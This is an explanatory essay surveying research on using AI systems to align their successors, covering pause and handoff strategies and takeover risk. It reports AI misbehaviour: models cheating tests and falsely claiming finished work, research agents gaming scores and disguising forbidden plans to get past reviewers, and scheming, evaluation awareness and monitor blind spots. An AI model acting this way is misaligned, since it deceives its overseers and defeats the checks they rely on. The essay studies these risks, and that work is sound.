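*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at AISI, models this arrangement as a chain of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Many copies of system N work with human researchers on aligning system N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, defined in this model as the estimated probability that system N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys system N+1, which joins the researchers assessing system N+2. The AIs do a growing share of the research, until people only steer it and review the results, much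 as a funding body does.

No earlier AI can vouch for system 0, so people have to establish for themselves that it is not scheming. This is easier when the system is weak. The paper points out that current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. But this advantage is shrinking because newer models such as Astra have more control over what they write down.

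At every later link, four conditions must hold:

1. System N must not be scheming, or its evidence about its successor may be false.
2. The step must be small enough for system N and its human colleagues to work out how to align system N+1.
3. The estimate must be *calibrated* and must show a low risk. An assessor is calibrated if, of all the systems it rates as 99% likely to be safe, about 99% are safe. A calibrated estimate of 60% would be accurate but no reason to proceed.
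4. People must be able to evaluate the research that system N+1 will produce, well enough to get a calibrated estimate for system N+2.

A board focused only on selling its next system could easily overlook the fourth condition. System N+1 might have no hidden objective and still produce safety research that nobody can evaluate, and then people could not rely on that research to decide whether to trust system N+2.

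### Three ways for the chain to fail

The chain can fail through sabotage. If system 0 is scheming and people wrongly clear it, it can undermine the research on system 1, and the damage may spread to every later system. The chain can also fail because system N and its human colleagues find no way to align system N+1. In that case they know they have failed, and the danger comes mainly from rivals or directors who want to go ahead anyway. The third possibility is an undetected error, where everyone has worked honestly but the safety assessment is convincing and wrong.

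The paper attributes undetected errors to questions that are hard to check. For example, someone has to judge how much a system's answers in honesty tests reveal about what it would do given the chance to cause serious harm. Even work that looks mechanical involves such judgements. An AI that tests another for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret the result.

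Scientists have often been wrong on questions like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. In alignment research, people could discover that a safety assessment was mistaken by deploying a misaligned system, which they might not survive.

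This contrast is slightly overstated for present systems. The attack on Hugging Face exposed mistakes in OpenAI's safety work without causing catastrophic harm, and the company changed its training and monitoring as a result. Errors in the early links may be discovered in the same way. The AISI researchers' argument is strongest for the later links, where a single failure could be catastrophic and the assessors would have to be right the first time.

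### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human safety researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. The AISI researchers give five reasons why AI-generated research may be worse in this respect:

1. Optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Alien mistakes. An AI can go wrong in ways that no human colleague would, so reviewers do not think to look. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
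3. Correlated research. Copies of one model share their training and internal settings, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Volume. AIs can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, with more hidden connections between the results.
5. Arguments beyond human understanding. A method for aligning a far superhuman system may rest on concepts that people cannot follow.

How much these reasons matter depends on the tier. People can still follow an intermediate system's reasoning, with effort, so the fifth reason hardly applies there. Alien mistakes should become less of a problem with experience, because a company that has seen one leaking file name can search for others. Experience helps less with optimisation pressure. If reviewers learn to spot a new kind of mistake and their verdicts go back into training, the system again learns to avoid only the mistakes they can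 spot. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but developers can train a model on its reviewers' verdicts far more intensively than a journal can train a scientist.

The paper cites figures that two developers reported for their own models as evidence that current models make such errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. The results show that models will present failed work as success, but not how often they would do so when testers did not know the answer.

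### Small errors along a long chain

Suppose a company makes ten safety assessments in a row, each with an independent 2% chance of a fatal error. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one fatal error is about 18%. To keep that total below 1%, the company would have to cut the chance of a fatal error in each assessment to about 0.1%.

Smaller steps require more assessments, each of which could be wrong. If the company halved the size of its steps and made twenty assessments, still with a 2% chance of error each, the chance of at least one error would rise to about 33%. Bringing it back to 18% would require roughly halving the chance of error in each assessment. Engels and colleagues found the same trade-off with intermediate overseers.

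A company might respond by checking every assessment several times. Suppose it runs five independent checks, each of which misses a given flaw 20% of the time. The probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that the checks share a blind spot and all miss the flaw, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about one in ten. Fifty checks with the same possible blind spot would still miss the flaw about one time in ten.

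The danger is greater when the evidence comes from many separate studies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical case in which system N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that system N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence, even though each reported its findings correctly. A shared assumption could also suddenly become false. For example, if system N+1 learned to influence its own training, that would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't.

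Relying on a few key papers instead of hundreds would reduce the problem, but the board would then have to trust whoever chose them, which may be the adviser. The AISI researchers suggest instead having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read. Developers would score the condensed version by how well a different AI could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. This would make the evidence easier to review, but it would not expose a mistaken assumption shared by all the original papers, because a condensed version with the same assumption would predict their conclusions well.

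### A basin of good deference

So far the chance of error has stayed the same at every link. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research hope it could fall. They want the first AIs to which people defer to spend much of their effort on making later deference safer, partly by improving their own alignment and judgement. The AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. The first AIs would then not have to be perfect, as long as they were good enough to start improving.

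The idea extends an older one about *corrigible* systems, which accept correction from people. A sufficiently corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the AIs must also manage the situation well, not just be willing to help. A system that sincerely wanted to help could still increase capability too quickly and then defer to a successor that it had failed to align.

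An illustrative calculation shows how much the total risk depends on whether the chance of a fatal error rises or falls from one assessment to the next. In every row, the first of ten assessments has a 2% chance of a fatal error.

| Chance of a fatal error at later links (illustrative) | Total over ten assessments |
|---|---|
| Halves each time | About 4% |
| Stays at 2% | About 18% |
| Grows by a quarter each time | About 50% |

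In the first row, the company could add more links at almost no extra risk, which is the situation Greenblatt and Stastny hope for. In the last row, the problems along the chain get harder faster than the advisers improve.

People could make up for some of the first AIs' weaknesses. If the AIs were good at everything except strategy, for example, people could make the strategic decisions until a later system was ready to. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest, as a reasonable target, AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgement and work about as hard at the task as people would. The AIs would have to remain aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work, while many copies worked in parallel and influenced one another. The two researchers guess that most of the difficulty is in matching the experts over any reasonable period, such as a month, rather than in extending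 that to a decade.

They mostly assume that developers deal with scheming separately, although they consider it a large part of the problem. They also set aside other causes of misleading tests, such as tampering with the training data or a model that behaves differently because it is obviously being tested. With these problems handled, developers could build tests of how well an AI does open-ended work, then improve the results without training the AI merely to pass. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which suggests that developers have not yet justified this assumption.

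The AISI paper also sets scheming aside, but is much more pessimistic. The disagreement is therefore about whether honest but imperfect AIs would find their own mistakes. Greenblatt and Stastny expect AIs to supply enough labour to pursue many strategies at once, and think experiments can settle many of experts' current disagreements. The AISI researchers reply, in effect, that extra labour does little good if neither the AIs nor the people can tell which results are right. Their objection is more persuasive for questions that no safe experiment can answer than for those where a wrong result soon causes a visible failure.

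Greenblatt and Stastny say it is unclear how the basin works, how easily AIs could get into it and whether it is real, though they are fairly confident that something like it exists. They think a more plausible worry is that it is very hard to reach. Staying in it might also take a lot of work. The extra effort could be negligible, or ten times the effort that goes into raising capability. The AIs might not know how much was needed, because progress on such questions is hard to evaluate.

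They tentatively estimate that, given a good start, the AIs would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with only a little lead time, such as a month. If the chance of a good start were, say, 50%, and the chance of success from there were 90%, the chance of both would be 45%.

There is some evidence that faults can persist through a chain. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI system that rewrites both a working agent and its own method of improving that agent. They contaminated the system's practice tasks with websites that used self-signed certificates, which are proofs of identity that a site issues to itself. The system added a standing instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary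 tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

The system in that experiment was trying to raise its scores, and nobody had asked it to look for security faults. The result therefore shows that a fault can persist while a system keeps improving, but not that a capable adviser searching for faults would miss this one. Pu and colleagues also cite another survey that found limited evidence of repair across successive systems, so the basin is still mostly hypothetical.

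### Research that looks right

Josh Clymer, a safety researcher, defends a similar plan against the objection that AI will produce sloppy alignment research that nobody can evaluate. He attributes this "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two longstanding critics of such plans. On this view, developers want help from AI because they do not know how to solve the problem themselves, so if they train an AI by rewarding the research they like, it will repeat their mistakes in a convincing form. Judging research is easier than doing it, but perhaps not by much. Clymer recalls that in 2021 people could read long debates between experts over how fast AI would take off and still not know who was right.

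His answer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025), is to reward good methods of inquiry instead of agreeable conclusions. Graders would score how an AI changes its mind in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they had no strong opinions, such as how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Developers would train several AIs under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. To answer a question such as whether to deploy a model, the parliament would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer.

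Clymer thinks developers should defer to the AIs if the AIs reach better conclusions than people otherwise would, though he does not expect the answer to be perfect. That standard is too weak for the board's decision about a successor if the directors can also wait.

To test the method, developers could train an AI only on material written through 2020, then see how well it forecasts later events and how many later research results it discovers. This would be good evidence of its ability in areas where people have since confirmed the results. It would be weaker evidence for alignment theories, because an AI that rediscovered the accepted ideas of 2025 would score well even if those ideas were wrong.

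Much depends on whether good habits learned on easy questions carry over to hard ones. Clymer expects the ability to find the truth to carry over eventually, because an AI that could not handle complex tasks would not yet be catastrophically dangerous. He is less sure that the willingness to report the truth will carry over. The training in effect rewards an AI for reasoning that looks sensible to people, and an AI could earn that reward by telling them what they want to hear. He finds it plausible that AI will be "egregiously sycophantic by default". He claims that honesty will carry over if the AIs start out roughly as earnest as human researchers and can keep one another that way. He accepts that developers still need research advances to rule out scheming and similar faults.

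The AISI researchers identify a further difficulty with training on easier questions. Suppose a developer wants an AI that can design a good test of honesty, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not measure honesty, the AI may become excellent at predicting their results but no better at designing a good test. The developer cannot discover this by scoring the AI's new tests, because judging whether a test measures honesty is the hard-to-check problem that the training was supposed to solve.

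Clymer's critics think he underestimates how easily bad research can fool people. One commenter on his post defines "slop" as subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work. When the commenter uses language models for mathematics or unusual algorithms, finding and fixing the mistakes seems to take longer than doing the work without them. Clymer replies that developers are training models to look for subtle faults, so the models should find them to the extent that people can identify such faults in training. This is a good answer for mistakes that a patient expert can find, but the AISI paper is mainly about mistakes that the expert also misses.

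The same critic objects that Clymer treats AIs as either plotting or basically sound. The critic expects most AIs to have unclear aims that shift with their circumstances, and thinks a group of them policing one another could drift in almost any direction. Clymer compares such groups to human societies, which set up agencies to deal with corruption even though they are full of people with conflicting aims. The comparison gives some reason for hope, but people have had centuries to learn how human institutions go wrong and have very little experience of how a society of AIs would change over years of unsupervised work.

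Another commenter distinguishes using AIs to speed up safety research from deferring to them. The commenter suggests that AIs with no interesting ideas of their own could still make that research five to ten times faster by carrying out week-long machine-learning tasks. People would choose the questions and interpret the results. The experiments so far support this modest hope much better than they support deference.

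### Experiments on AI researchers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues ran early experiments on whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger system. They introduced *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels and may outperform it. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered. For example, a weak model might score 60%, and a strong model trained on correct answers might score 80%. If the strong model scored 75% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it would have recovered three-quarters of the gap.

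Results from the method suggested that a supervisor's mistakes need not limit its successor. However, the researchers needed the correct answers to measure how much of the gap they had recovered, and the board has no correct answers about an untested system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that by 2026 AI agents were optimising this measure themselves. The paper's concern is the next stage, when AIs also invent the measures. A flaw in one of these measures would affect all the research that used it.

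*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers connected with Anthropic, comes much closer to one system aligning another. It covers ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to correct a small open model. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and tested it on three to five benchmarks. They then shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

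The study scored each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. They never saw the test questions, and the study rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

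For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all the tests with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misconduct over several turns of conversation. However, the improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of the varied set that people had chosen.

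Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. But the safety researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited somewhat from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many plausible methods quickly and cheaply.

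In an experiment that resembled one step between tiers, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score in the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

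This is encouraging for small steps, since a weaker system did useful work on a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score, and the study did not test whether the improvement survived further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 had no part in deciding whether the model was safe to release. It improved a score that people had chosen, and such an improvement is much easier to check than a judgement that the score measures everything important.

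Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. But copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases. They might share a blind spot, so the true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%.

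Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. A new fault may have no benchmark, particularly if it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. They propose training a model to forecast such faults from past generations. It would see only what developers knew about one generation, and its predictions would be checked against the problems found in the next. However, there are few past generations to learn from.

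The agents did much worse when they had to decide what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

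They rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and come up with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

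The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". An adviser would make the same mistake if it tried a few tests for scheming, found nothing and reported that the successor was not scheming.

The agents showed poor judgement but do not seem to have been dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The papers were plainly bad and the reviewers caught the faults, so this failure differed from the one that the AISI researchers fear. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. A company assessing a new kind of system may have no one who knows the answer that well.

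The case studies covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the first set-up is less likely to have caused them. Developers have since released stronger models, but they also did poorly on work that calls for judgement in METR's November results.

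Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. The tasks were different. The agents found methods that worked when people supplied good measures, but when they had to decide what evidence would settle a question, they chose badly and drew unsupported conclusions. A safety assessment requires both kinds of work. The present system might therefore be very useful for correcting known faults in its successor and still be a poor judge of whether the successor is safe.

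The AI reviews in the case studies were another hopeful sign. Each agent could ask another AI to review its draft, and over fifteen rounds of revision these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, though they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool. A board could use an AI reviewer's criticisms even if the AI that wrote the research ignored them.

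Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A company could test whether its AI reviewer does better than that by giving it a mix of sound safety assessments and ones in which staff had planted serious faults. The test would cover only the kinds of faults that people know how to plant.

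## At which capability level to pause or hand decisions over

If the present system can correct known faults in its successor but can't judge whether the successor is safe, the board will want a more capable system to judge it. But that system would be harder to check and more dangerous if it was misaligned. The board therefore has to choose two capability levels, one at which it pauses further increases and one at which it lets AIs decide.

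### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs help enormously with safety but could not yet overpower people. For a good result, the AI's help must be enough to make later systems safe, and the AI must not overpower people first. Some made-up numbers illustrate why such a sweet spot might exist.

| Tier (all figures illustrative) | Chance that its help is enough | Chance that it overpowers people | Chance of a good result |
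|---|---|---|---|
| Competent expert | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Top expert | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Somewhat beyond any expert | 75% | 35% | 49% |
| Far beyond any expert | 90% | 70% | 27% |

With these numbers, the top-expert tier is best. The weaker system is safer but contributes too little, and above the top-expert tier the danger grows faster than the help. If the chance of being overpowered were instead 80% at all three upper tiers, none of them would do as well as the competent-expert tier, and the company should stay there.

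Even if a suitable capability level for pausing exists, the company may overshoot it. The company also needs time at that level, because if rivals push it to move on after six weeks, it gets only six weeks of help from its AI advisers there.

Carlsmith's condition depends on what the AIs can do, regardless of their goals. Within the sweet spot, people could discover that their AIs had been working against them and still survive. Fully deferring to the AIs removes that protection, so the right capability level for deference needs a separate argument.

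### Only a little above the minimum

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research think the AIs people defer to should be only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy. They would prefer the first such AIs to be no smarter than top human experts. Those AIs would still be very fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, one AI would do two and a half years' work in a month, and the company could run many copies.

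Greenblatt and Stastny expect scheming to become more likely as AIs get smarter. A less capable AI is also easier to oversee on any given task, so developers have a better chance of training it to make an honest effort at work they can't check. If that training fails, the weaker AI will find it harder to take over.

More capability could also make deference safer, since a cleverer AI might notice a danger that a top expert would miss. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that the best level might be higher than they think. The best level depends on whether extra capability reduces the risk of bad judgement faster than it increases the risk of scheming. They expect this to be hard to estimate even when the decision has to be made.

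The minimum level is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which skills it includes. AIs might need to be able to learn new subjects as well as a top human expert can. If so, the minimum is dangerously high, because AIs can train on far more data than any person could read, and an AI that learned that well would probably be far beyond people in most fields. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively think AIs could manage without this skill by using more data and their other advantages.

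Suppose the imagined company's experts put the minimum somewhere between levels 5 and 7. If the board hands decisions over at level 5, the AIs may not be capable enough, but if it waits for level 7, it may take on the dangers of two levels it didn't need. Testing the AIs on the actual work could narrow the range. For example, the agents that wrote two rejected research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies were evidently below the minimum.

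Greenblatt and Stastny recommend this kind of deference mainly to developers who can't get more time. They think deferring in a rush carries huge risks and would much rather people gain time for safety work first.

### Plan A: years at the level of top experts

Governments could provide that time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which they do. Its six authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project. In their Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, and developers in many countries raise capability slowly and in the open. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it, but does predict the effects that would follow.

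The letter comes from an earlier scheme that ranks plans by how much political support they need. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a Plan A in which strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company being two to nine months ahead, and Plan D on a small team inside a company that gives it little support.

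Without the agreement, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises what happens instead:

| Period | Capability under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make their agreement. Companies stop developing new models but go on using existing ones. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies put AIs to wider use in stages, with capability capped at the level of top human experts. |
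| 2035–2039 | The cap stays where it is while alignment research matures. |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the cap, provided the evidence of safety is good enough, and AI develops into superintelligence. |

Plan A is in effect an attempt to stay in Carlsmith's sweet spot by treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the cap works. In the early 2030s, both countries raise the cap at the same time and rate, and the resulting AIs are available to everyone. The cap stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant people. Current alignment methods might still mostly work on such AIs, and people could still contain them if the methods failed, whereas they could not contain a superintelligence. Meanwhile, billions of copies could work on alignment.

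It also answers the objection that no company can risk stopping there alone. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, told Axios that the world is heading for a "really scary status quo", and he wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

The authors do not want the pause to last much longer than that. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons:

- Agreements between rivals break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
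- Some computing power would stay hidden. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country training AI in secret on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Chips and methods keep improving, so that eventually a university laboratory might be able to train a dangerous AI.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait for AI that could help prevent them.

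*A short summary of AI 2040* gives the first two as the main limitations of Plan S, a complete and permanent pause. A reader commenting on the scenario pointed out a further problem. Chip factories keep expanding under Plan S, so if the agreement failed, developers would resume with much more computing power and could advance faster than if they had never stopped.

Under Plan A, the pause has no fixed end and may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But the pressures against a long pause would also remain. If, for illustration, the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving would be about 60% over ten years and about 36% over twenty. If alignment were still unsolved in 2045, governments would have to choose between AIs they did not trust and an agreement that might soon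 fail. Asked for his overall view, Kokotajlo said he does not think people will solve these problems in time.

Politics is the more obvious difficulty. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders put aside politics, personal interest and greed. The American president refused a much milder slowdown in September 2026, which supports this criticism. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that they wrote the plan for a crisis severe enough to change leaders' minds. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) still admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

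### The roadmap for a company with months to spare

One of the scenario's supplements, an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen, is for a company that has no treaty to rely on. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. Its leaders would make large sacrifices for safety, including a delay of several months, but would still be inclined to press on. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap "a very rough draft" and do not claim that the plan is safe. They write that with so little time, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

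The roadmap has four phases:

1. *Preparation* has already begun. AIs are too weak to threaten humanity's survival directly, and they do not yet transform safety research. This phase ends when AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold.
2. *Mitigation and elicitation* begins once scheming is plausible and schemers could cause serious trouble. The company guards against them and also works on *elicitation*, which means getting AIs to do their best work on safety.
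3. In the *pause*, the company stops raising general capability. It spends most of its lead on making its AIs fit to take charge, but keeps some of it for them to use afterwards.
4. *Post-handoff*, the AIs manage the development of later systems, and the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy. The AIs must either stay ahead of rivals without losing their alignment or find a way to hold the rivals back, for example through a deal or regulation.

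By default, the pause begins at the *minimum handoff level*. A system is at this level if its general abilities would be enough for a handoff, assuming it was aligned and developers had improved a few specific skills where necessary. It must at least be able to automate both AI research and ongoing technical safety work. This level depends only on capability, so a schemer can reach it, and the company still has to establish that the system is aligned.

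The company would wait until the minimum handoff level to pause because AI would by then speed up safety research more. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a six-month lead and wants to leave two months for the AIs. If it pauses early, when AI doubles the pace of safety research, the other four months produce eight months' worth of work. If it pauses at the minimum handoff level, when AI multiplies the pace by ten, they produce forty months' worth. Pausing at that level would also let the company study the systems it hopes to trust. Going further before pausing would add danger, along with capability that the handoff does not require.

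This reasoning assumes that the company can reach the minimum handoff level without disaster. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control on the way in exchange for more time at the end. The reasoning also assumes that people can keep up with the research. If they could check it at only three times the normal pace, the forty months' worth of work would fall to twelve. Greenblatt and Larsen expect a limit of this kind. People would have to slow more capable AIs down to understand their work, which is one reason Greenblatt and Larsen would not normally raise capability further before the handoff.

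Shulman also thinks that a pause is most valuable once AI is automating AI research. But a company that saves its whole pause for that stage may then have no means of stopping. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management that will let them brake later. A company could follow some of this advice without using up much of its lead, for example by rehearsing a halt for a few days.

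Greenblatt and Larsen list several exceptions to their default. The company should pause earlier if it can't safely hold systems at the minimum handoff level, or if its lead is large enough for two pauses. It should also slow down early if its security is so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods, because those rivals would then slow down too. It might go beyond the minimum if it had methods it trusted to prevent scheming in stronger systems.

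A company might also decide against a handoff altogether. It could stop, let itself be overtaken and give its safety research to whichever company took the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this politically unlikely, because chief executives will want to stay ahead. Rivals might also fail to use the research properly, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this argument could be suspiciously convenient for a leading company. Alternatively, the company could create computer emulations of human brains, which could work at AI speed and reduce the need to trust AI judgement. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous funding, which is too long for a company with a 12-month lead.

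Most companies may pause for less time than the roadmap requires. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead. This was only a show of hands, but it is what many insiders expect. At ten times the normal pace, that one month would produce ten months' worth of safety research, a quarter of what the company in the example had.

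Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to pass the minimum handoff level without a deliberate decision. People would formally remain in charge but become too slow to follow events, and AIs would run development because nobody else could. The two consider this worse than watching for the threshold and then handing over on purpose.

### If judgement arrives last

The minimum handoff level is harder to use because the necessary abilities may not all arrive together. Developers can train AIs most easily on work with checkable results, such as programs that either run or fail. AIs may improve more slowly at conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence of honesty. The weak results on open-ended research in late 2026 fit this pattern.

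Suppose a safe handoff requires level 6 in both engineering and conceptual judgement, but judgement always lags engineering by two levels. Engineering will have reached level 8 by the time judgement reaches level 6. Greenblatt and Larsen recognise this possibility and note that AI might already be speeding up AI research enormously when systems first become fit for a handoff. The company would then have to hold a much more dangerous system than the default plan implies.

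It could instead pause when engineering reaches level 6 and try to improve judgement alone, or have people do the conceptual work for a while. The roadmap allows for both. But training judgement on its own is difficult because there are few answers to train on, and people doing the conceptual work would slow down AIs that work 30 times as fast.

In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader doubted that AIs would be good enough at philosophy for the later parts of the scenario. A co-author agreed that this "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Under Plan A, many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years, and the co-author hopes some of them would make progress on the problem. That is a reason to prefer a long pause at the top-expert tier, but a company with a six-month lead can't count on having years.

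### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

A company can also make a handoff without noticing, because the word "handoff" covers two different events. Kokotajlo's *Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes them. In a *trust handoff*, people put AIs in a position where they could successfully betray them, and so rely on the AIs choosing not to. In a *decision handoff*, AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs them. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

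The imagined board would hand over trust if it let its AI system run the company's network security, monitor other AIs and train its own successor. The directors could still vote on every major question and believe they had handed over nothing. In principle, they could also hand over decisions without handing over trust, if other safeguards would stop the system from harming them. Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine on a large scale, so he usually expects trust to be handed over before decisions.

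Kokotajlo thinks powerful people will probably hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AIs might control their own data centres and improve themselves, which would let them take over if they wished, while people still insisted on approving each useful thing the AIs did. The world would then risk a takeover for little benefit. He is not confident of this, partly because a gap between handing over trust and handing over decisions may be sensible if the AIs are trustworthy but have different values from the people they serve.

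People might reasonably trust AIs before they are sure of them if every alternative is worse, as in an arms race close to war. Rival states might also want AIs to enforce an agreement because they trust the AIs to keep their word more than they trust each other. Someone who co-wrote Redwood Research's proposal commented on the essay that giving up control could be right even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming. For a full decision handoff, he wanted AIs that did not seek power, were wise on the hardest questions and really tried to do what people wanted. He suspected that wisdom and effort might be larger obstacles than power-seeking. Another commenter warned against treating a handoff to untrustworthy AIs as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

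A different critic found the idea of a trust handoff too vague. A company's employees could probably destroy it if they all decided to, but nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. AIs throughout an economy might also be able to take over if they all acted together. If that is enough to count as a trust handoff, almost any wide use of AI is one, and people who disagree about whether to allow one may not be disagreeing about anything definite. The critic would rather ask how much oversight remains, and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the comparison with employees and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms. A board could use both approaches by asking which systems could ruin the company today, and what would stop each one.

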